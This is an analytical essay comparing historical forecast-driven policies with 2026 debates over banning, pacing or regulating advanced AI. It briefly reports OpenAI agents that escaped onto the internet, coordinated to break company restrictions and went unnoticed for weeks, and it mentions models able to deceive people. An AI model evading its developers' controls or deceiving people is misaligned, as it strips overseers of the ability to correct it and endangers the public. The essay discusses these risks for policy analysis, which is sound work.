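It is too early to know whether the thresholds that AI companies set will work. But governments and companies acted on extrapolated trends long before AI, and historians can now compare some of those projections with what happened. Four well-documented cases are the American "missile gap", China's one-child policy, the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s and the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

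Three of the four policies turned out badly, but that doesn't mean such policies fail three times in four. People remember these cases because so much went wrong or right. Histories rarely cover routine successes, such as a town that projects school enrollment from its count of four-year-olds and builds enough classrooms.

### The missile gap

The missile gap began with American estimates of Soviet bombers. In July 1955, American air attachés in Moscow watched 28 long-range Bison bombers fly past at an air show. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had built about twice as many, and used the floor space of the Bison factory to estimate how fast it could build more. By 1956, the official American estimate was that within four or five years the Soviet Union could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States.

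The journalist Fred Kaplan, in an account reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, writes that economists at the CIA then studied photographs of the bombers' tail numbers. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14 and in 20 to 24, but none ending in 15 to 19. The factory was evidently building bombers in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force assumed, so the estimate of its output was about double the actual figure.

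In August 1957, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Intelligence agencies dropped their forecast of a large Soviet bomber fleet and instead predicted 500 Soviet ICBMs by the end of 1962. According to Kaplan, the Air Force had essentially replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number.

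The agencies lowered their forecast in February 1960, but it was still far too high. The table compares the lowered forecast with the number of launchers the Soviet Union had, as analysts later established.

| Date | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140 to 200 | 185 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250 to 350 | 385 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350 to 450 | 640 | 91 |

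By August 1958 there was already reason to doubt the forecast, because the CIA had detected only six Soviet tests of intercontinental missiles. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made America's Atlas missile, knew that a missile needed about twenty tests before it was ready, so either the count or the forecast had to be wrong. Lanphier, whose company could expect to sell more missiles if the Soviet force was large, said the count was wrong.

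The Army and Navy made the lowest forecasts of Soviet missile numbers, and theirs were closest to the truth. Few people took these forecasts seriously, partly because both services competed with the Air Force for money and would gain from a lower estimate of the threat. The head of naval intelligence had also refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb. Every forecaster had either an interest in the answer or a poor record, and nobody had photographs of most of the possible missile sites.

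Strategists at RAND tested how much their conclusions depended on the number of missiles. The only figures they had seen were the Air Force's, which showed 500 missiles, so they thought it cautious to try 150 or 250. They did not know that other agencies expected as few as 50. Changing an assumption is a good test only if the analyst tries values that informed critics believe.

After Sputnik, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Satellites settled the argument over the missile gap only after that build-up had begun. The first successful satellite, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. In September 1961, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) lowered the estimated number of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Bird and Bird conclude that the gap was in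 America's favour by 1961, and probably had been since 1959.

By then the American programmes were well under way, and they proved hard to reverse. In 1967 the country had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and another 656 on Polaris submarines, according to the "Mutual Deterrence" speech by Robert McNamara, the defence secretary (McNamara, 1967). He conceded in the speech that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

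Intelligence forecasts were only one cause of the "missile gap" crisis. The CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) concedes that they contributed, but attributes the crisis to the effect of Soviet missile and space successes on everyone, including the analysts. The CIA had an obvious reason to prefer that explanation, but Sputnik did frighten people who never saw an intelligence estimate.

### China's one-child policy

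In the late 1970s China's leaders wanted to raise income per person but worried that population growth would cancel out the gains. The most influential projections came from Song Jian, a Soviet-trained missile scientist. *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), by the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, traces how Song adapted work by the Club of Rome, a group known for warning that growth would exhaust the world's resources, and persuaded the leadership that one child for almost every family was "the only way out".

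Song's group calculated that if women kept having three children each, as they had in 1975, China would have more than four billion people by 2080. The arithmetic was reasonable. A population stays level in the long run at about 2.1 children per woman, so with three, each generation is about 1.4 times as large as the last. Over a century, or about three and a half generations, that multiplies the population by 3.5. China started with almost a billion people, many of them young.

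The weak point of this calculation was its assumption that women would go on having three children each for a century. Fertility was the number changing fastest, having roughly halved during the 1970s from nearly six children per woman to fewer than three. Song also ran projections with lower fertility, but the large totals were the strongest argument for drastic action.

Some specialists, including Liang Zhongtang, argued for allowing two children, born several years apart. Law & Liberty attributes the engineers' victory to the prestige of their military work, although they knew nothing about population studies. Song also "wowed" officials at important meetings with computer projections, according to Marketplace's (2010) summary of Greenhalgh's book on the policy.

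China introduced its one-child policy in 1980. The country's population peaked at about 1.41 billion in the early 2020s, far below the projected four billion, and supporters of the policy have claimed that it prevented 400 million births. Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015) dispute that claim in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*. As much as three-quarters of the fall in fertility since 1970 came before the policy began, and they attribute most of the later fall to economic development.

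(This does not show that persuasion alone would have worked. The government was already using coercion in the 1970s, when it generally limited families to two children in cities and three in the countryside. Local officials monitored women's menstrual cycles and pressed those who became pregnant without permission to have abortions.)

China's leaders suggested in 1980 that they might adopt a different policy in about thirty years. It took 35 years to allow two children, and Law & Liberty notes that it took only five more to allow three. A government can repeal a birth limit in a day, but it cannot undo forced abortions and sterilisations, which peaked in 1983. It also cannot quickly restore the number of young adults, since fewer girls born in 1985 meant fewer women who could become mothers in 2015.

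### Internet traffic and the fibre boom

In the late 1990s, people in the telecommunications industry often claimed that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days. The figure came from UUNET, a large internet carrier owned by the telephone company WorldCom. The US Department of Commerce included it in a 1998 report on the digital economy.

AT&T researchers Coffman and Odlyzko checked the claim in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998). They found that traffic had grown about that fast for a while in 1995 and 1996, when the web was new, but by the time the industry was extrapolating that rate, growth had slowed to doubling about once a year.

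Traffic that doubles every hundred days grows by a factor of about 12.6 a year (2^3.65, because a year contains 3.65 periods of a hundred days). Over three years it would grow about 2,000-fold, compared with eightfold if it doubled annually.

Companies nevertheless borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable across continents and oceans. Odlyzko found that traffic kept roughly doubling each year into the early 2000s, very fast growth but not nearly enough to fill the cables. Engineers had also learned to send far more data through each fibre. Prices collapsed and several carriers failed, including WorldCom, which had also committed a huge accounting fraud and went bankrupt in 2002.

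The investors could not get their money back, and many employees lost their jobs. But the cables still worked, and other companies bought capacity cheaply and used it for years. Of the three mistaken projections, this one did the least lasting harm because the excess capacity was useful.

### The ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Scientists could measure CFCs building up in the air but were much less sure how much ozone they would destroy. Over the next decade, published estimates of the eventual loss rose and fell between about 3 percent and nearly 20 percent.

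DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, argued for years that the evidence was too weak to justify strict controls, and several European governments also resisted them. Then in 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring, which none of the models had predicted. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists had not yet firmly established that CFCs were the cause.

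Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol before the science was settled. Industrial countries committed to halving their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and governments agreed to review the evidence at least every four years. They could tighten the cuts on listed chemicals without negotiating a new treaty. As the evidence grew stronger, they used these provisions in 1990 to set a 2000 deadline for ending CFC production in rich countries, and in 1992 to move that deadline up to 1996.

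The ozone layer is now recovering. In its 2022 scientific assessment, the United Nations projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

If the chemists had been wrong, companies would have wasted some money on substitutes but could have started making CFCs again. The effects of waiting would have been much harder to undo, because common CFCs stay in the atmosphere for roughly fifty to a hundred years.

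### What separated the cases

| Case | Data | Independent check | Could it be undone? | Provision for revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap | Very little before satellites | Decisive, but late | Hardly, once the missiles were in place | Regular new estimates, while the weapons programmes continued |
| One-child policy | Fertility was falling, but the most alarming projection held it constant | Specialists objected and lost | The rule could, but not the harm | A possible change after thirty years |
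| Fibre boom | Correct for 1995–96, then out of date | Published in 1998 and widely ignored | The money was gone, but the cables were useful | None in common, though each firm could stop building |
| Montreal Protocol | Good on CFCs, poor on future ozone loss | Many research groups | Mostly | Reviews at least every four years |

The ozone treaty succeeded even though estimates of future ozone loss differed by a factor of about six and none predicted the Antarctic hole. Its first step was affordable, fairly easy to reverse and useful across most of that range, and the treaty scheduled reviews for governments to reassess it.

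An independent check helped only when it reached people who were willing to change their plans. Coffman and Odlyzko published theirs while companies were still planning many of the cables. President Eisenhower had an aide investigate why the bomber forecasts had failed, and the answer made him sceptical of the missile forecasts. But he could not justify his doubts publicly without revealing the U-2 flights, which his critics in the Senate knew nothing about.

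The comparison is limited because only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. These advantages made agreement easier than it might be in another field, and without them even a well-designed treaty might have failed.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip company Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, which he later revised to every two years. Sarma and colleagues describe how "Moore's law" then became a target. The American chip industry based its technology plans on it, so companies responsible for different parts of the manufacturing process knew what the others would need and when. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace.

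A forecast is most likely to be self-fulfilling when the people who believe it also control what it predicts. Chipmakers could work together to put more components on a chip. The fibre companies believed their forecast too, but it didn't come true. They could lay more cable, but they couldn't make people send 2,000 times as much data.

AI companies fall between the two. They control how much computing power they buy, but have much less control over whether hospitals or courts will find the resulting systems useful. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. An investor who uses steady growth in computing power as evidence of future growth is therefore relying partly on other investors continuing to expect that growth.

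Forecasts about a rival can also be self-fulfilling. McNamara said that American planners had to assume "a worst plausible case" about Soviet forces. If both sides do this, each side's precautions make the other's worst case look worse. McNamara described this "action-reaction phenomenon" in missile defence (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). If America built a large defence, the Soviet Union would want more missiles to overcome it.

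The missile gap probably fed the arms race in the same way. The Soviet Union had 91 launchers in mid-1963. McNamara later told President Johnson in a *Draft Memorandum* that he expected it to have 600 to 700 by fiscal year 1968, more than the intelligence agencies predicted. But the Soviet build-up also had causes other than the American one. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, reported in 1961 that the missile threat was a bluff, but also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles because it was putting so much effort into them.

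A warning can also lead to action that prevents what it predicted. *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (Newman et al., 2009) modelled a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3 percent a year, and found that about two-thirds of the ozone would be gone by 2065. In the real world, where CFCs were regulated, most people noticed nothing, so someone who knows only the outcome could easily mistake the warning for a false alarm.

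Supporters of the one-child policy can also argue that the forecast of four billion people did not come true because the policy worked, but the evidence for the ozone controls is stronger. Scientists tested the chemistry of ozone loss in laboratories and in the stratosphere, and measured the fall in ozone-destroying chlorine after the controls began. In China, most of the fall in fertility came before the one-child policy. To tell a disaster that policy averted from one that was never coming, officials need a record of what was happening before they acted and a tested account of how the danger would have developed.

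### Does AI 2027 encourage fatalism or a race?

AI 2027 describes a scenario in which an American company races a Chinese rival to superintelligence. Saffron Huang, who works on the effects of AI on society, argues in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted* that the scenario's smooth story and its forecasters' credentials make the future look almost inevitable. Huang thinks it should have identified where people could change the outcome. A friend of Huang's who works in AI safety found the scenario discouraging.

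The scenario does contain a choice, since its two endings depend on whether a committee votes to slow down. Huang and her interviewer, Jessica Dai, find this bleak too, because a couple of votes on a small committee decide humanity's fate while everyone else can only watch. They contrast this with climate forecasts, which scientists often publish with the action they think the evidence calls for.

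Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on the scenario, replied to Huang that the forecasters did not want a self-fulfilling prophecy and did not expect to have that much influence. They planned to publish recommendations later, and thought these would make more sense once readers understood where AI was heading. They also preferred a broad public debate to persuading a few powerful people in private. Huang thought Kokotajlo was underrating the group's influence and asked why it had not waited to publish the forecast and recommendations together.

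In a later interview, jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction*, Kokotajlo was more worried about a race than about fatalism. AI companies might quote AI 2027 to raise money and go faster, or cite the Chinese rival in the story as a reason to cut corners on safety. Kokotajlo said this "does keep me up at night a bit", but argued that companies would find another excuse if AI 2027 did not exist. Kokotajlo compared keeping quiet to refusing to mention a cliff in case the bus driver accelerates, since the public needs to know about a danger to avoid it.

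That defence holds only if the scenario affected companies little and the public a lot. This is possible, since the companies had mostly made up their minds already, but the evidence is thin. The survey that the AI Futures Project chose for grading its scenario showed no rise in public attention to AI, which is weak evidence against both Huang's fear of widespread despair and Kokotajlo's hope of alerting people.

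The missile gap is a reason to take the fear of a race seriously. American officials then, as now, had poor information about a secretive rival, and some of the people warning them stood to gain from a build-up. Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety concerns and does not want a race, but he can't control how others use his forecast. The closest equivalent to the satellites would be reliable information about the rival's actual progress.

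Forecasters can reduce the problem by saying what they assume people will do. The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts, for example, assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If governments do slow it, a later date will not show that the forecasts were wrong. The group has also answered part of Huang's criticism with *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it had published by July 2026, more than a year after the scenario. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) present it as a proposal rather than a prediction.

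## Should AI development be restricted on the strength of a forecast?

People who have heard Kokotajlo's warning about AI still have to decide how to respond. In the second half of 2026, Americans argued for four responses: stopping AI development, slowing it, adding safeguards, or continuing because competitors were close behind.

### A ban and a pause

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or AI capable of planning and carrying out the "disempowerment of humanity". It would also halt work on advanced AI until a new federal department had written rules for reviewing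 models. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

Sanders and Casar argue that companies have already lost control of what they build. The press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI that found their own way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Its failure to contain these agents doesn't show that a more capable system would be impossible to contain. Some people in the industry support the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thinks "an existential catastrophe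 for humanity" is the most likely result of the current path.

The case for a permanent ban doesn't depend on when superintelligence arrives. If nobody can control such a system, it will be dangerous whenever it is built, and governments ban private nuclear weapons without waiting for an accident. If superintelligence is fifty years away, a ban on it alone would have few drawbacks in the meantime. The only forecast supporters need is that the system would be uncontrollable, though that raises the dispute over extinction probabilities again.

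The case for the pause does depend on timing, because the pause would stop work now. It makes sense if dangerous systems might arrive before a department could write rules for them.

The ban would also cover much more than superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. One trait is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors have said that today's models can already automate research, so on their own account the bill would outlaw AI that people now use. They could reply that a ban must apply early, since a law that took effect only once superintelligence existed would be too late. But then they can't also defend the ban as costing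 almost nothing until superintelligence is near. (Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only AI that builds better AI.)

If the forecast is wrong, people lose whatever advanced AI would have done for them during the ban. Dario Amodei of Anthropic believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, in which case even a short delay would do terrible harm. His forecast is also speculative, so the harm from a ban is about as uncertain as the danger it is meant to prevent.

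Congress could repeal the ban, but a company the government had dissolved would be hard to rebuild. A 2025 open letter, which more than 50,000 people have signed according to the AI Safety Newsletter, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. The bill's summary gives no such condition for lifting the permanent ban.

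### Slowing down

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing AI down. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, notes that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their request therefore depends only on the modest forecast that the world may one day want to slow AI and that the tools will take time to build. The signatories want to secure the option of slowing AI later, as the power company secured an option with its land and permits.

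AI companies that favor a slowdown want government help because no company wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma. They might all prefer that everyone slow down, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and said that companies must slow down now. He thought a 2023 proposal to pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study how these behaviours arise and how to prevent them. Amodei believes that an extra year or two spent on this work could greatly reduce the risk. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had reached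 a similar view. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him saying that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer.

Amodei's urgency comes from his worry that within six to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nobody was hurt in the OpenAI incident, and the economic damage was minimal. If time horizons double every four months, they will grow roughly three- to eightfold in that period, but no one has measured whether that is enough to turn a harmless break-in into a global one. Amodei's date is a speculative forecast by someone who has unusually good information but also runs an AI company.

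In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the argument into an outline for a law. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) summarises its main parts. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it, and give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Government testers could block releases and training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

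Suppose a company normally needs six months to develop each much stronger model. A 90-day wait would add at most three months per model, or only a month and a half if its researchers kept working at half speed with the old model. The waits alone would therefore take three to five years to delay development by one year, but Amodei is worried about the next 12 months. Most of the delay he wants would have to come from the power to block training.

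A great advantage of the wait is that it slows fast progress much more than slow progress. If AI could help build its successor in a month, a 90-day wait might stretch each step from one month to four, but if each step took two years, the wait would lengthen it by an eighth at most. A government could therefore adopt the wait without knowing how fast AI will improve itself, and would lose little if the improvement turned out to be slow.

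The power to block training is a much bigger step. Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* calls it close to a licence to train, since an agency could stop a model that was too capable for its safeguards even without an imminent danger. If the forecast were wrong, the agency might hold back useful models for years. OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal the same day, calling for shared limits on AI capability that rise only as companies prove their safeguards. It does not mention a waiting period or any way to enforce the limits.

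Anthropic has begun a weaker version of the plan on its own. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, and it has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls these steps experiments, and Anthropic can end them at any time.

### Preparing for the impact

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor objected to treating AI as something like a separate species. Their "normal" technologies include ones that changed the world, such as electricity and the internet. They recommended that governments concentrate on resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They argued that restricting powerful AI to a few companies may reduce resilience, because a flaw in one company's model could then affect everybody.

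Resilience measures can work without controls on who has AI. A company that makes DNA to order can check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous virus, whichever model designed it. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records can recover from a cyberattack by a criminal, a foreign army or an AI agent that nobody controls. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, people would still need these defences under an American ban or waiting period, because they would be exposed to models developed elsewhere.

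They accept that slowing change can buy valuable time, but write that some people come to treat preserving the status quo as the goal, such as those who resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They also think that some of the industry's strongest critics share its chief executives' assumption that capability alone decides what happens to society. Anyone who believes that will see slowing capability as the main way to stay safe.

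If AI turns out to be less dangerous than people fear, money spent on resilience is mostly not wasted, since hospitals need protection from ordinary criminals too. The ministry's testing laboratory and expert staff did well in the regret comparison for the same reason. The position is much weaker if AI turns out to be more dangerous, because it relies on a forecast that harm will come slowly enough, or in small enough doses, for thousands of organisations to prepare. If that forecast proved wrong, a government that had relied on it could not go back and impose the restrictions earlier.

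### Entrenchment and rivals

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is normal, because established companies often want regulation that keeps competitors out.

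Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, favours regulation and agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. But when Amodei proposed slowing down in September, Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so Karpf asks why anyone should let the industry police itself. Amodei's November plan partly addresses this concern, since Congress would write the rules and a public agency could overrule the companies.

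It is less clear whether the plan would protect Anthropic. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small company would have few new costs until it caught up. A waiting period would also narrow the leader's lead if competitors could keep working through it. But a newcomer that reached the frontier would need an agency's permission to continue, and Anthropic would already have the staff and evaluators to get that permission. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent the morning Amodei published the plan, which suggests that investors did not expect it to hurt the company much, though the price was already volatile.

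Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the full argument about rivals in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to give the country that had it a decisive military advantage, like the one better technology gave America and its allies in the 1991 Gulf War. He warned that democracies might never recover if a dictatorship built it first. He also thought that a lead of a year or two would make AI safer, because a country only two months ahead couldn't stop to fix a problem without risking its lead.

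Amodei accepts much of this and gives it as a reason not to pause. He estimates, according to Parekh, that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China. If waiting delayed each of their models by three months and Chinese companies didn't slow down, that lead would last for two to four models. Amodei therefore wants both tight controls on exports of AI chips and an agreement with China. Sanders and Casar also want international agreements and export controls, but they would start a pause without waiting for either.

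The rivalry argument depends on a forecast nearly as bold as the one behind the ban, though its supporters often present the argument as the realistic alternative to speculation about superintelligence. It rests on the assumption that AI will soon be powerful enough for a lead of a few months to decide the balance of power. If AI does become that powerful, a system that escapes its developer's control will also be very dangerous. If AI's effects arrive gradually instead, as Kapoor and colleagues expect, losing a few months matters much less. The complaint about regulatory capture doesn't have this problem, because it is mainly a forecast about politicians and companies.

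| Position | Forecast it needs | Cost if the forecast is wrong | Can it be reversed? | In time if progress is fast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban and pause | Nobody could control superintelligence, and dangerous systems may arrive before rules do | Years of lost benefits, and perhaps a lead lost to rivals | By repeal, though dissolved companies may not return | Yes if Congress passed it now, which is unlikely |
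| Pacing | AI is improving faster than safety work, and extra months would help | Months per model, or longer if an agency blocks training | Each wait ends by itself, but the agency stays | Some company measures are in place, but the law probably won't be |
| Resilience | Harm will be slow or small enough to prepare for | Severe harm before the defences are ready | Spending can stop, but the harm may be permanent | Only in part |
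| No new limits | Rules would protect incumbents, or rivals would overtake | A disaster that nobody had the power to prevent | Parliament can act later, but can't recall copied models | There is nothing to set up, and no protection either |

The ban and the pacing law both have poor prospects. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as chilly. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks they could pass an AI bill. But Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and without his signature a bill would need a two-thirds majority in each house to become law. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking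 tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If his forecast of six to 12 months is right, any law may come too late.

### Will people see the danger in time?

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI will do limited damage before it does severe damage. If it will, a government can start by building resilience and add restrictions later, but if the first serious failure is a catastrophe, the government has to restrict AI beforehand.

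Both sides can cite the incident at OpenAI. It was a clear warning that did very little harm, which is what people who prefer to wait hope for. But OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice it, and a more capable group of agents could have done a great deal in that time.

Whether to act on a forecast also depends on the type of danger. Banks and hospitals suffer small cyberattacks all the time and learn from them. There might be no smaller outbreak to learn from before someone starts a pandemic with an AI-designed virus. An official could reasonably wait for visible warnings before acting on cyberattacks and still want early controls on models that can help design viruses.

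### How fast can defences grow?

AI also helps defenders. Parekh reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, with its models doing much of the finding. But Anthropic has excellent engineers and controls the machines it needs to fix. A small hospital may depend on a scanner whose manufacturer no longer updates the software, and finding a flaw sooner doesn't help the hospital pay for a replacement.

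Kapoor and colleagues think organisations change slowly, which creates a difficulty because organisations have to change to become resilient. An attacker can use a new model without a committee's approval, but a hospital's security team probably can't. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want serious reforms of institutions. But if they are right about how slowly institutions change, the need for resilience is partly a reason to gain time, and a temporary limit on the most dangerous models could be one way to do that.

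### Do temporary limits end?

Some temporary limits on AI have ended quickly. In June 2026 the American government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Fortune (2026) reports that access returned after several weeks. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September and resumed in October. In both cases a powerful company was losing money every day and wanted the limit to end.

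Older cases suggest that how a limit is supposed to end matters a good deal. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. They met the following February at Asilomar in California, agreed on safety precautions and let most of the work resume. In 1976 California banned new nuclear power plants until the federal government approved a proven way to dispose of the waste permanently. The government never did, and the ban was still in force almost fifty years later.

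Sanders and Casar's pause is more like the nuclear ban, because it has no end date and would last until a department was running and had written its rules. A president could prolong the pause by leaving the department short of staff, or end it quickly with weak rules. Congress could keep a president from prolonging it by making the pause expire after, say, 18 months unless Congress voted for an extension.

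Under Amodei's proposal, the waiting period has an end date, but a block on training a model would last until its safeguards were good enough, with no time limit. He wants the law to define a process for these decisions so that they are not arbitrary or secret. For people who fear permanent restrictions, the main things to examine are that process and who can appeal.

### What would change their minds?

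Kapoor and colleagues think AI is good at tasks whose answers are easy to check and much worse at open-ended work. They plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, which is the clearest test proposed of their position. So far, expert reviewers have firmly rejected the agents' papers. If reviewers began to accept them, that would weaken one of the main reasons Kapoor and colleagues have for doubting very rapid self-improvement. Governments would then have less time to build resilience, and the case for pacing would be stronger. Repeated rejections would weaken Amodei's case, since he thinks AI's help with AI research is the main cause of the recent acceleration.

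Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would persuade it. Another escape like OpenAI's, at a company that had already slowed down and spent the extra time on safety, would be strong evidence that slowing down isn't enough. If the evaluators inside the companies confirmed that several new generations of models had produced no escapes, that would be a reason to relax the limits.

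To give up a ban, its supporters would need evidence that people can control a system more capable than themselves. Researchers could look for such evidence by training a powerful model to pursue a hidden goal and asking independent teams to find it. If the teams kept succeeding as models improved, the case for a permanent ban would weaken, though supporters could fairly say that a superintelligent system might hide its goals better than any model tested.

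Critics who fear that a law would entrench the leading companies could count how many new ones reach the frontier in the years after it takes effect. If newcomers kept arriving, the law would not be protecting the leaders very well. Critics who fear China would need to see it accept the same limits and let outsiders verify them. America and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but neither can yet check whether the other is secretly training a more powerful model.
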